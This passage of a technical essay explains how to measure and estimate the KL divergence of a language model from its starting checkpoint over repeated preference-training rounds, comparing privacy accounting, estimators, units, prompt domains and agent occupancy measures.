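However, the sum can be a very loose bound on KL. In the three-response example, the max divergences are ln 2 and ln 1.5, which add up to 1.10 nats, while the total KL is 0.405. In the normal case, the reward has no upper limit, so the max divergence is infinite after a single round. If rewards lie between 0 and R, one exact round has a max divergence of at most R/β, and developers could calculate a limit of K·R/β before training. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum and may raise the probability of some responses by more than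 that. Developers also can't check every possible response, and the largest log-ratio in a sample may be far below the true maximum.

### The parallel with privacy accounting

Researchers in differential privacy have worked on a similar problem of adding up a total. Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in a dataset. Analysts add random noise to each result. The privacy loss is the log of the ratio between an output's probability and its probability if one person's record were different. In the strictest version, this loss never exceeds a chosen number ε, so ε limits the max divergence.

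Each new analysis of the same data adds to the loss. Older theorems gave the total only if analysts fixed the number of analyses, and the ε for each, in advance. In practice, an analyst might keep asking questions until a noisy answer passes some threshold, much as a development team decides on another training round after seeing the results of the last. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define two tools for this situation:

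- A privacy odometer gives a running upper bound on the loss so far, with no limit set beforehand.
- A privacy filter takes a budget and halts the analyses before the loss exceeds it.

A record of total divergence after each round would serve as an odometer, and a divergence budget would serve as a filter. Model developers have a practical advantage over analysts because they can measure a finished round and go back to the previous checkpoint. An analyst's filter must act before the loss occurs, since analysts can't take back a published answer.

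Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the ε values gives a valid odometer and filter, even when analysts choose each value as they go. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a privacy-tracking tool, notes that the resulting bound is no looser than the standard theorem's bound for fixed values. As in the proof for max divergence, this is because each limit holds for every possible output.

A tighter theorem, advanced composition, allows a small chance that the bound fails. In exchange, the bound for k analyses with a small ε grows roughly with the square root of k. Rogers and colleagues show that analysts can't simply apply this theorem to values of ε they chose along the way. They construct a valid filter with somewhat worse constants and prove that in some cases any odometer must give a slightly looser bound than the filter. Estimates of total divergence that assume rounds partly cancel deserve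 similar caution when developers use the results to decide whether to continue.

The parallel fails for KL because the usual privacy theorems compare the probabilities of the whole record of outputs, since an analyst sees the output of every analysis. Each analysis adds a new part to that record, and every term in the sum averages over the same record, so the KL divergences add. In preference training, each model replaces the previous one, and only the last model answers the user. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, treats chains of distributions separately, with a weaker inequality.

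The closer match is group privacy, which bounds how much an output's probability can change when k people's records differ. The proof changes one record at a time, as training changes the model one round at a time. *Concentrated Differential Privacy: Simplifications, Extensions, and Lower Bounds* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that runs from KL at order 1 to max divergence at infinite order. Higher orders give more weight to large log-ratios. If each change produces a divergence of at most ρ times the order, for every order above 1, then k changes produce at most k²ρ times the order. Normally distributed noise reaches this bound exactly. With ρ = 0.5 and ten changes, the bound at order 1 is 50 nats, the same as in the ten-round example. If each change's max divergence is instead capped at a fixed value, the bound for k changes grows only in proportion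 to k.

Taking an inequality from the same paper to the limit of order 1 gives a bound for two training rounds:

KL(π2 ‖ π0) ≤ 2 · KL(π2 ‖ π1) + D2(π1 ‖ π0)

where D2 is the Rényi divergence of order 2. In the normal case, both sides equal 2 nats. For the one-in-a-million response, the bound is 7.84 nats and the true total is 6.21. A limit on the total can therefore come from round measurements, but the first round needs a measure that is sensitive to rare, large increases. KL alone isn't enough.

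### Changing rewards and inexact training

Developers usually fit a new reward model in each preference round, so the β/k rule rarely applies exactly. The analysis in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* allows the reward to change between rounds, and each exact round multiplies the current model's probabilities by exp(r_k/β), where r_k is that round's reward. After K rounds, the final model depends on the sum of the rewards, and the total divergence depends on how much the rewards agree.

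Suppose ten rewards are jointly normal over π0's responses, each with variance 1, and β = 1. The round divergences sum to 5 nats in every case below.

| Correlation between any two rewards | Total divergence after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 45.5 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 |
| 0 | 5 |

The sum is right only when the rewards are uncorrelated, which is unlikely in practice because successive reward models are trained to predict the same judge's preferences. They therefore share the judge's consistent likes and consistent mistakes. Chance errors from a limited set of labels should be less correlated if each round uses fresh labels. A steady bias towards flattery would therefore contribute to the fast, quadratic part of the growth, while chance errors would add up more slowly.

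Stopping each round early lowers both the sum and the total, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the ratio between them. If every round in the normal case moved the mean reward only half as far, the sum after ten rounds would fall from 5 to 1.25 nats and the total from 50 to 12.5, so the total would still be ten times the sum. Real networks also change in ways that the reward doesn't require, and these changes can reinforce or cancel each other, so the β/k rule is only approximate in practice. The two summarization runs that Ackermann and colleagues matched by this rule can't have produced the same model, because their gold rewards differed.

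Divergence adds up differently when training pulls the model back towards the original reference in every round. *Faster WIND* (2024) analyses a form of repeated best-of-n training that does this. Each round's influence shrinks by a constant factor with every later round. If that factor is 0.8, the influence falls to about 11% of its initial value after ten more rounds. The weights on all rounds sum to at most 1/β, however long training lasts, whereas with fully refreshed anchors they sum to K/β after K rounds.

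*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) describes the opposite danger in a method where a model learns from a teacher that is an exaggerated version of itself. The teacher multiplies the difference between the model's final predictions and those from an earlier stage of its computation by 1 + w. If the model fully matched the teacher before every refresh, and the earlier stage stayed fixed, k refreshes would multiply the difference by (1 + w)^k, or about 58 for ten refreshes with w = 0.5. The proposed method waits to refresh the teacher until the model's average divergence from it falls below a threshold, which slows the refreshes but doesn't limit their number.

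### Measuring the total directly

A team that has only the divergence measured in each past round might try to correct the sum of those measurements. In the normal-distribution case, if every round pushes in the same direction, the square root of the total divergence equals the sum of the square roots of the round divergences. The table shows how well this correction works on the examples above.

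| Example | Sum of round KLs | Square-root correction | True total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer, two rounds | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Second round undoes the first | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0 |
| One-in-a-million response | 1.70 | 2.42 | 6.21 |
| Best-of-4, five rounds | 3.18 | 15.9 | 5.93 |
| Normal reward, ten rounds | 5 | 50 | 50 |

The correction works well in two cases, but it is far too high in two others and far too low for the rare response. A developer cannot tell from the round KLs which case applies.

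It is better to keep π0 and measure the latest model's KL from it after every round. A KL penalty already requires the same calculation against its anchor, so this adds only one more scoring pass over a sample of responses. The estimate has sampling error, but it is valid regardless of how the rewards changed or how completely each round trained.

Developers can measure the total divergence without the intermediate models, but keeping those models helps them find out how much each round contributed. If they score the same responses from πK under each model, the telescoping identity divides the measured total exactly among the rounds. In the one-in-a-million example, the first round would account for 4.60 of the 6.21 nats, although only 0.08 was logged for that round.

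## Choosing the divergence, the unit and the prompts

Even a direct measurement of πk against π0 depends on several choices, and some of them can change the result a hundredfold. Developers should settle these choices before the first round, because once they have seen the results, they can usually find a version of the measurement that the model passes.

### New behaviour and lost behaviour

KL(πk‖π0) is large when the new model often gives responses that are unlikely under π0. The reverse divergence, KL(π0‖πk), is large when the new model almost never gives responses that π0 gave fairly often.

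Suppose that a model has two ways to handle a vague request: it can answer straight away or ask a clarifying question.

| Chance of a clarifying question | KL(πk‖π0) | KL(π0‖πk) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.1% to 10% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Falls from 10% to 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The gap can be much wider. For the earlier harmful response that rose from one in a million to 50%, KL(πk‖π0) is 6.21 nats, but KL(π0‖πk) is only 0.69. If π0 had given the response once in a billion attempts, KL(πk‖π0) would be 9.67 nats and KL(π0‖πk) would still be 0.69. But if πk never asks a question that π0 asked 10% of the time, KL(π0‖πk) is infinite and KL(πk‖π0) is only 0.11.

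KL(πk‖π0) is the better choice for the limit, because over-optimization and harmful outputs are mostly problems of new behaviour. KL(π0‖πk) is worth recording too, since it can show that the model has lost a skill or a cautious habit. It also takes less compute, because developers can sample π0's responses once, before the first round, and then only score them under each new model, whereas KL(πk‖π0) needs fresh responses every round. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(π0‖πk) "forward KL". That name is easy to confuse with "reverse KL", so a written budget should give the formula.

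Developers must also choose the text for comparing the models. A model writes a response one token at a time, and the KL for the whole response is the sum of the divergences between the two models' next-token predictions. For KL(πk‖π0), the text must come from πk. Some researchers instead use fixed texts from another source, a practice called teacher forcing. This avoids generating text, but it can miss what the model does after openings that don't appear in the fixed texts.

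For example, suppose training raises the chance of opening with "Great question!" from 1% to 50%. After that opening, the new model's flattery adds 4 nats of divergence, while after any other opening the two models behave identically. The true KL(πk‖π0) is 1.61 nats for the opening plus half of 4, or 3.61 nats. Measuring on a fixed set of plain answers would capture only the 1.61 nats from the opening.

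### Nats per token and nats per response

A divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 500-token response. Each token is then, on a geometric average, about 10% more likely under the new model than under π0, and over the whole response these factors multiply to about 5 × 10²¹. By comparison, best-of-1024 sampling is only 5.93 nats from its source, or about 0.012 nats per token at the same length.

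Longer answers affect the two units differently:

| Model's responses | Tokens | Nats per response | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before lengthening | 500 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Twice as long, with similar changes throughout | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Twice as long, with added text that both models predict equally well | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |

The last row, which omits the small divergence from continuing where π0 would have stopped, shows that padding can halve the per-token divergence without undoing any of the change. A per-token average can also hide a short but decisive change. If π0 complied with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts and the new model always complies, the divergence is at least 6.9 nats. Most of that could come from the first few words, but 6.9 nats spread over 500 tokens averages only 0.014 nats per token.

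A per-response limit is harder to meet on tasks that need long answers, but the response is still the better unit for the budget because the mathematical bounds apply to whole responses. At 50 nats per response, for example, the bound from Pinsker's inequality allows the average reward to rise by five times the reward's entire range, so it is too loose to rule out any possible rise. Developers can also record nats per token and average length to see whether a rise in divergence comes from longer answers or from larger changes per token.

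Anyone who reports nats per token also has to say how they averaged. If a 10-token response has 5 nats of divergence and a 990-token response has 9.9, dividing total divergence by total tokens gives 0.015 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' rates gives 0.255, because the short response then counts as much as the long one.

Per-token and per-response figures are easy to mix up when comparing papers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports a DPO preference margin of about 7 at the end of training, with β = 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged over tokens. This is a log-ratio gap of 14 nats per token. Almost all of the gap came from rejected responses becoming less likely, by a factor of about 1.2 million per token. Many of these responses were 86 to 100 words long, so the log-probability of a whole response would have fallen by more than 1,000 nats. Even a fall that large adds almost nothing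 to KL(πk‖π0), because the new model hardly ever generates such responses.

The same experiment also gives a reason to fix the numerical precision. The margin was about 7 with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits, as in training, but about 3 when the same adapters ran on the uncompressed model. The margin isn't a KL divergence, but both depend on the same log-probabilities. Developers should therefore score πk and π0 at the same precision, preferably the one users will get.

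### Prompts and domains

The average divergence over prompts can be small even when the model has changed a lot on a few of them. An average of 0.5 nats per response could mean that the model moved by 0.5 nats on every prompt, or that it moved by 50 nats on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest. If that 1% consists of questions about medication, the average is little help in judging whether the model is safe to release.

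Developers should measure divergence on prompts held out from training, because a model may change differently on prompts it has trained on, and users will mostly ask other things. They should use the same held-out prompts in every round so that the measurements are comparable. This leaves less data for training, and the prompts become less representative as users make new kinds of requests. Developers can correct for that change with a second sample of recent requests, but they then have to score π0 on it too, as well as responses from earlier rounds' models if they want a trend.

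Setting a separate limit for each domain, such as medicine, coding or requests that the model should refuse, makes it harder for the average to hide a change in one domain. Training can have uneven effects, as Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on math or programming and tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness and flattery. After supervised fine-tuning, 18 of 60 combinations of model and measure had shifted by more than five percentage points by their statistical test, while 32 were equivalent to the original within that margin. The changes ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers shifted only three of the 60.

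They then added a KL penalty to the supervised fine-tuning of two of the models. With the strongest penalty, the average absolute change in a finer set of measures fell from 4.7 to 2.3 points, and the number of shifted results fell from 32 to 13 out of 112, but some behaviours still ended up well away from where they started. This shows that the average change can be acceptable even when one area changes a lot. Elcock and colleagues measured behaviour in each domain rather than KL, so their results don't show that the divergence itself was concentrated.

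The limits shouldn't all be equal, because the same training can produce very different divergences in different domains. Jing and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that sets a target probability for each token in a demonstration and otherwise changes the original model's predictions as little as possible. They set targets that closed half the gap between the original predictions and complete certainty about the demonstrated tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, these targets diverged from the original model by 0.739 nats per token on science and 0.363 on math.

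Part of the reason is that models already give many tokens a probability close to 1. In one set of demonstrations for computer agents, the original model gave 87% of the tokens a probability above 0.9. Jing and colleagues prove that, in an idealized case, raising the share of uncertain tokens from 10% to 50% multiplies the average KL per token by five if the change to each uncertain token stays the same. A limit that suits one domain may therefore be far too loose for another with more predictable text.

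Each additional domain requires more computation. One domain with 1,000 prompts, four responses per prompt and 500 tokens per response requires generating 2 million tokens per round and scoring them with both models. Ten such domains require 20 million. More limits also mean more false alarms. If each of ten domains has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its limit through sampling error alone, at least one will do so in about 40% of rounds.

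Developers can't name every domain in advance, so a high quantile of the divergence across prompts is a useful third check. The 99th percentile, for example, is the value that only 1% of prompts exceed. This check needs many prompts. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a 1% group, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300. Even with 1,000 prompts, only about ten readings lie above the 99th percentile, so the estimate depends heavily on those ten. Developers need 10,000 prompts to get about ten readings above the 99.9th percentile.

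Each prompt also needs several responses. With only one, an unusual sample can make the model seem to have changed a great deal on that prompt. Four responses reduce this noise but are too few to find rare behaviour within a prompt. If the model gives a harmful response to a prompt 1% of the time, four samples have only about a 4% chance of including one.

### How recent experiments measured divergence

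Three experiments from 2026 made quite different choices. None of them involved repeated preference rounds, but each compared divergence with some loss of ability.

| | Math reinforcement learning | DPO on financial filings | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Forward KL | KL(new‖original) | KL(original‖new) |
| Prompts | 1,000 held-out math problems | One task: extracting details from filings | 32 held-out examples in each of four domains |
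| Text compared | Four sampled responses per prompt | Correct answers | First 128 tokens of demonstrations |

The math experiment comes from Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They used GRPO to train two 1.2-billion-parameter models of their own and two Qwen3 models, with either AdamW or Muon as the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. For the Qwen3 models, a higher KL on math prompts generally went with lower average scores on six unrelated benchmarks, but it had no consistent link to how well the models predicted general text and chats. For the smaller models, KL was more closely related to those prediction losses than to the benchmark scores.

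For all four starting models, the optimizer with the lower KL also gave the better average score on the six benchmarks. This is weak evidence because most differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Both Qwen3 models also scored slightly higher on average after training than before, so they showed little forgetting for KL to predict. If Zhao and colleagues use "forward KL" in the same sense as Jing and colleagues, Zhao's results concern lost behaviour more than new behaviour.

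Their experiment is evidence against measuring the change in a model's weights instead, which would require no prompts. Muon changed the weights 1.7 to 3.7 times as much as AdamW (measured by the square root of the summed squared changes) but didn't cause systematically more forgetting.

The DPO experiment shows the risk of measuring KL on only one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the average KL on correct answers to the extraction task never rose above 0.083 nats per token, and accuracy on that task fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%. On a second task, sorting requests into five categories, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. The paper didn't measure KL on the sorting task and warns that the model may have drifted further there.

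Another of its measurements supports that warning. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 0.15 nats per token on extraction and by 1.47 on sorting. On a third task, writing calls to software tools, it fell by 1.04, but accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points. The comparison suggests that similar amounts of drift can do very different amounts of damage, although a fall in the probability of correct answers is not the same as KL.

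Jing and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between drift and retained ability. They compared several fine-tuning methods by KL from the original model and by how many of the original model's successes the new model could repeat, averaged over eight benchmarks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more drift generally went with fewer retained successes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DFT, which gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability, moved the model far from the original but retained many successes. Rho-1, which trains only on selected tokens, moved it less and retained fewer. On one set of programming problems, the model's score rose from 68.8% to 71.7% with DFT and fell to 30.2% with Rho-1. A divergence limit set between the two would have rejected the DFT model and accepted the Rho-1 model.

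Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement. The training examples averaged about 4,000 tokens, so the first 128 tokens of similar examples cover only a small part of a typical response. Measuring only those tokens would not detect a model that starts its reasoning normally and goes wrong later. The comparison also used only 128 examples, with text written by other models. But even a perfect measurement of KL couldn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, because KL adds up both, so developers need ability and safety tests alongside the budget.

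### Agents that act over many turns

An agent takes a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, and each action affects the situations the agent faces next. A small change in its choices can therefore greatly change how often it faces each situation.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, distinguish two ways of comparing agents. A divergence over actions asks how differently two agents would act in the same situation. The usual KL penalty in RLHF is of this kind. A divergence over occupancy measures also takes into account which situations the agents reach. An agent's occupancy measure gives the share of its time that it spends in each state s taking each action a:

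μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σt γ^t · 1{st = s and at = a}]

The sum runs over all time steps t, and the indicator 1{…} equals one when the agent is in state s and takes action a at that step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose an agent fixes software in 100 steps, and its first step is to open either a test copy or the live system. π0 opened the live system 1% of the time, and the new agent opens it 50% of the time. After that, the two agents act identically in every situation. The KL of the first action is 1.61 nats and the rest are zero, so the average is 0.016 nats per action. But the new agent spends about half its time in the live system, where π0 spent about 1%. If all steps have equal weight, the KL between the two occupancy measures is 1.61 nats, a hundred times the average over actions.

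The action divergences over the whole run also sum to 1.61 nats. If the steps are equally weighted, the environment is the same, and the situations come from the new agent's own runs, this sum is never smaller than the KL between the occupancy measures. A limit on the sum is therefore safer than a limit on the average. But the sum also counts harmless changes. If the new agent words each of 100 messages differently, at 1 nat per message, the total is about 100 nats, and the 1.61 nats from opening the live system are hard to notice.

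Comparing the agents only in situations recorded from π0's runs is riskier. In those runs, π0 seldom enters the live system, so they provide little evidence about what the new agent does there.

Occupancy measures are harder to estimate than action probabilities, because developers can't get them directly from the model's outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a second network to tell the two agents' states and actions apart. For a language agent whose state includes the full record of its actions, almost every state is unique, so developers would need to group states. A simple option is to list consequential situations, such as having write access to a live system or sending a message to someone outside the company, and count how often each agent reaches them. Both agents must attempt the same tasks in the same environment, and rare situations require many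 runs. If π0 reaches a situation in 1% of runs, 300 runs will contain only about three cases.

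## Estimating the divergence from samples

Developers can't compute KL(πk‖π0) over every possible response, so they estimate it from a few hundred or a few thousand samples and compare the estimate with a budget. Several formulas are in common use. They give nearly the same result while the model is close to π0, but many rounds of training can move the model far enough away that one formula's estimate can be 26 times too high.

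### Three estimators

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimators. Each uses the ratio r = π0(y)/πk(y) for a response y sampled from πk. The ratio is below 1 if training made the response more likely.

- k1 = −log r, the ordinary log-ratio
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

Developers compute one of these for every sampled response and average the results. The table applies them to the earlier three-response example at the end of round 2, where the true KL is 0.405 nats.

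| | Plain | Flattering | Refusal | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | | |
| k1 | −0.847 | 1.099 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.88 |
| k2 | 0.359 | 0.603 | 0 | 0.470 | 0.19 |
| k3 | 0.486 | 0.432 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.14 |

k1 is unbiased, which means that its average over all possible samples is the true KL. But it is noisy, because positive and negative values have to cancel. k2 is never negative and varies less, but it is biased, here by 0.065 nats.

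k3 reduces the noise without adding bias. The average of r over πk's responses is 1, because multiplying π0(y)/πk(y) by πk(y) and summing gives the total probability under π0. Adding r − 1 to k1 therefore leaves the average unchanged. Since r is high when k1 is low, the two fluctuations partly cancel. k3 is also never negative, because log r can't exceed r − 1. This argument requires πk to keep some probability on every response that π0 can give. If πk has completely lost responses that made up 10% of π0's probability, r averages only 0.9 and k3 is 0.1 nats too low on average.

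The picture changes as the model moves further away. Suppose that the log-ratio over πk's responses has a normal distribution with mean D, which is then the true KL. Its variance must be 2D, or r would not average 1. The averages and variances follow:

| Estimator | Average | Variance of one value |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | D | 2D |
| k2 | D + D²/2 | 2D² + 2D³ |
| k3 | D | exp(2D) − 1 − 2D |

For particular distances, these formulas give:

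| True KL | SD of k1 | Average of k2 | SD of k2 | SD of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 17.5 | 17 | 148 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,300 | 505 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The first two rows agree with Schulman's simulations, which used 10 million samples each. He found that k3 had no bias and about the same noise as k2 or less, and judged k3 the better of the two. But his tests stopped at 0.5 nats, and in the normal case k3 is less noisy than k1 only up to about 0.63 nats. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) also warns that k3 can have severe bias and infinite variance when the two distributions have very different tails.

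### Far from the starting model

The last row of the table matches the earlier example, in which ten rounds with the same reward ended 50 nats from π0. With 400 responses, the standard error of k1 is 10/√400 = 0.5 nats. The estimate will fall within about one nat of the true value 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

On the same 400 responses, k3 almost always comes out one nat lower than k1. It equals k1 + r − 1, and r is close to zero for every response in the sample. A typical response has r = e⁻⁵⁰, and even the lowest log-ratio will be around 20, which makes r about two billionths. For r to average 1, the sample would have to include responses that are much more likely under π0 than under πk. Half of the average comes from responses with log-ratios below −50, which πk produces about once in 10²³ attempts. No developer will ever sample such a response, but k3 is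 still unbiased because its value there would be enormous.

For whole responses, the average of k3 can be at most one nat below the average of k1, because r is never negative. An error of one nat is small when the divergence is 50 nats but serious when the budget is only 5.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, observed k3's shortfall in a real model. They used DPO to train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 short prompts. Averaged over the prompts, k1 gave 6.76 nats and k3 gave 6.28. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. When they multiplied r − 1 by the best coefficient, estimated from 1,000 samples, the bias disappeared but the estimator did no better than k1.

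Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r. Responses missing from the samples could also lower it, since an average r of 0.52 in the samples would produce the gap of 0.48 nats. They attribute k3's high variance to rare negative reviews, which the model often wrote before fine-tuning. The problem was worst for neutral and negative prompts.

Some developers instead apply k3 to each token and add up the results. Suppose the 50 nats come from 500 independent tokens, each with a normally distributed log-ratio of mean 0.1. The sum of the token-level k3 values has a standard deviation of 3.3 nats per response, compared with 10 for k1. The standard deviation is lower because each token's probabilities have changed only a little.

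The k3 estimator works badly where training has nearly eliminated a token. If a token's probability falls from 10% to 0.1%, the true KL at that position is 0.10 nats, but k3 gives 94 if the model samples that token and 0.005 otherwise. With 100 such positions in each response, k3 averages the correct 10 nats per response but is about 0.5 for 90% of responses. Over 400 responses, its standard error would be about 1.5 nats, compared with 0.07 for k1.

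### Adding exact next-token divergences

Amini and colleagues' method avoids most of these problems. At every position in a sampled response, both models produce a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so developers can calculate the KL between the two next-token distributions exactly, without relying on the token that πk sampled. They add these values over all positions and average the sums over responses.

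Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its exact average given what is already known, in this case the text so far. Amini and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased, is never negative, and never has higher variance than k1.

The earlier "Great question!" example shows what the method removes. Training raised the chance of that opening from 1% to 50%. Suppose the text after it adds exactly 4 nats every time.

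| Sampled opening | k1 | Sum of exact next-token KLs |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 7.91 | 5.61 |
| Any other | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| Average | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Standard deviation | 4.30 | 2.00 |

The exact calculation gives 1.61 nats for the change in the opening, whichever opening the model sampled. The remaining variation comes from whether the response went on to the flattering text, and no calculation at the first position can remove it.

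On the film reviews, the method lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. With one sample, the variance therefore fell by about half, the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give.

Computing the KL over the whole vocabulary adds little computation, because both models already calculate these scores when they process a response. Memory can be a problem, since a 500-token response with a vocabulary of 150,000 has 75 million next-token probabilities per model. Developers can avoid storing them all by computing the KL one position at a time and discarding the probabilities after each. An inference service that returns only the few most likely tokens doesn't provide enough information for this calculation.

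### Standard errors with several responses per prompt

For N independent values with standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√N. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, because divergence is consistently higher on some prompts than on others. If developers sample several responses per prompt, they should average the values within each prompt and compute the standard error from those averages.

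Suppose the true divergence has a standard deviation of 10 nats across prompts, and estimates from single responses to the same prompt also have a standard deviation of 10 nats. With four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the correct standard error of the average is 0.35 nats. Treating all 4,000 responses as independent gives 0.22, which is too small. One response to each of 4,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.22, so new prompts are more useful than repeated responses if developers only want the average. Checking the divergence on individual prompts still requires repeated responses.

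Differences between prompts also limit the benefit of exact next-token divergences. Amini and colleagues calculated their standard deviations over repeated samples from the same prompts, so the reduction applies only to variation within prompts. Halving that variation in this example would lower the standard error with 1,000 prompts only from 0.35 to 0.34.

### Rare responses and the missing upper limit

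The standard error is reliable only if the sample includes the kinds of response that contribute substantially to the KL. Suppose πk shows some behaviour once in 1,000 responses, and each response that shows it has a log-ratio of 200. If such a response is 500 tokens long, its tokens are on average about 1.5 times as likely as under π0. The behaviour adds 0.2 nats to the KL.

If a behaviour appears in one of every 1,000 responses, with a log-ratio of 200 nats, it contributes 0.2 nats to the divergence. A sample of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it, in which case the estimate is 0.2 nats too low. If the sample contains exactly one example, the behaviour adds 0.4 nats, twice its true contribution. The standard error calculated from a sample with no examples is also too small. If the other log-ratios have a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.09 nats, while the true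 standard error is 0.30. Resampling the same 500 responses, as in a bootstrap, can't reveal the missing behaviour. Developers need about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Exact next-token divergences help only with the first step into the behaviour. If the behaviour begins with an unusual token that has a log-ratio of 10, the calculation includes that token's 0.01 nats in every response, even when πk samples a different token. The other 190 nats come from later tokens, which add 0.19 nats to the expected divergence but are counted only in responses where πk enters the behaviour.

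A larger sample makes the problem less likely but never gives a guaranteed upper limit on the KL. Suppose a statistical method, applied to 500 sampled log-ratios, gives an upper limit of 5 nats with 95% confidence. A second model differs only in one response out of 10,000, where the log-ratio is 100,000. Its KL is about 10 nats higher, yet 95% of samples of 500 would miss that response, and the method would then give the same limit. Any finite limit fails in the same way if the log-ratio of the unseen response is large enough.

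A log-ratio of 100,000 is implausible for a response of ordinary length, but developers have to rule it out by assumption. Two possible assumptions give very different limits:

- If no log-ratio exceeds 1,000, the unseen responses could still add about 6 nats to a sample of 500. At 95% confidence, a kind of response that never appeared could make up as much as 3/500 of the model's output.
- If the standard deviation of the log-ratio is at most 10, a general inequality (Cantelli's) puts the 95% upper limit 2.2 nats above the average of k1 over 400 responses. Assuming that the average is also approximately normal reduces this to 0.8 nats.

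The same samples can't confirm either assumption, because the evidence against it might be in the responses they missed.

A lower limit on the KL needs no assumption about extreme log-ratios. Developers can choose a cap before sampling, such as 100, and replace every higher log-ratio with it. On average, the capped estimate is no higher than the true KL, and a single extreme response can add at most 100/N to it. Very negative log-ratios are rare because r averages at most 1, so the chance of a log-ratio below −t is at most exp(−t). Without an assumption about extreme log-ratios, samples can therefore show that a model has exceeded its budget, but not that it has stayed within it.

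### Reusing samples from the starting model

Reweighting a stored set of π0's responses saves the compute of sampling from πk every round, but it can severely underestimate the divergence. Each response gets the weight w = πk(y)/π0(y), and the expected value of w · log w under π0 is exactly KL(πk‖π0). In the 50-nat example, however, the largest weight among 1,000 stored responses would be only about e⁻¹⁸, so the estimate would almost always be close to zero.

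A common variation divides every weight by the sum of the weights. The resulting shares, λ1 to λN, add up to one, and the estimate is

Σi λi · log(N · λi)

This self-normalized estimate lies between zero, when all the shares are equal, and log N, when one response has all the weight. With 1,000 samples, it can't exceed 6.9 nats, so a model 50 or even 500 nats from π0 would still pass a budget of 7 nats. An estimate of 50 nats would require at least 5 × 10²¹ samples.

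Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (October 2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, proved that for any sample size, the estimate's expected value is less than the true KL plus log 2 (0.69 nats). Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible average overestimate is closer to 0.15 nats. The theorem requires independent samples, a finite KL and two distributions that can produce the same set of responses, but it doesn't require any limit on the weights or their variance.

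The bound applies to the estimate's average over repeated sets of samples, so the estimate from a single set can exceed it. If the average over many sets is 5 nats, the true KL must be above 4.3 nats. The theorem doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, so a low estimate isn't evidence that the model is close to π0.

The results are more useful for a system that reweights samples when it answers users. In soft best-of-N, the system draws N responses from π0 and picks one at random, favouring those with higher rewards. Phan and colleagues prove that this system's divergence from π0 is no greater than the expected self-normalized estimate. Since each estimate lies between zero and log N, developers can calculate an upper confidence limit on the divergence from repeated sets of samples without assuming anything further about extreme weights. In a test with eight possible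 outputs, the expected estimate closely followed the exact divergence, which the researchers could calculate. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that has been through preference training, because such a model doesn't produce its responses this way.

### When the sampled model isn't the scored model

All the estimators that use πk's responses assume that those responses were sampled from the same distribution that gives πk's log-probabilities. But developers often generate responses with a fast inference engine and compute their log-probabilities with the training software. The two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, because they round numbers and order calculations differently.

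If μ is the distribution that actually generated the responses, the average of k1 is

KL(μ‖π0) − KL(μ‖πk)

The first term is the divergence of the system that produced the text, and the second is the mismatch, so k1 underestimates that system's divergence by the size of the mismatch. A mismatch of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens. Using k3 doesn't solve this because, according to PyTorch's documentation, token-level k3 is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the scored distribution. With tokens from another source, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL.

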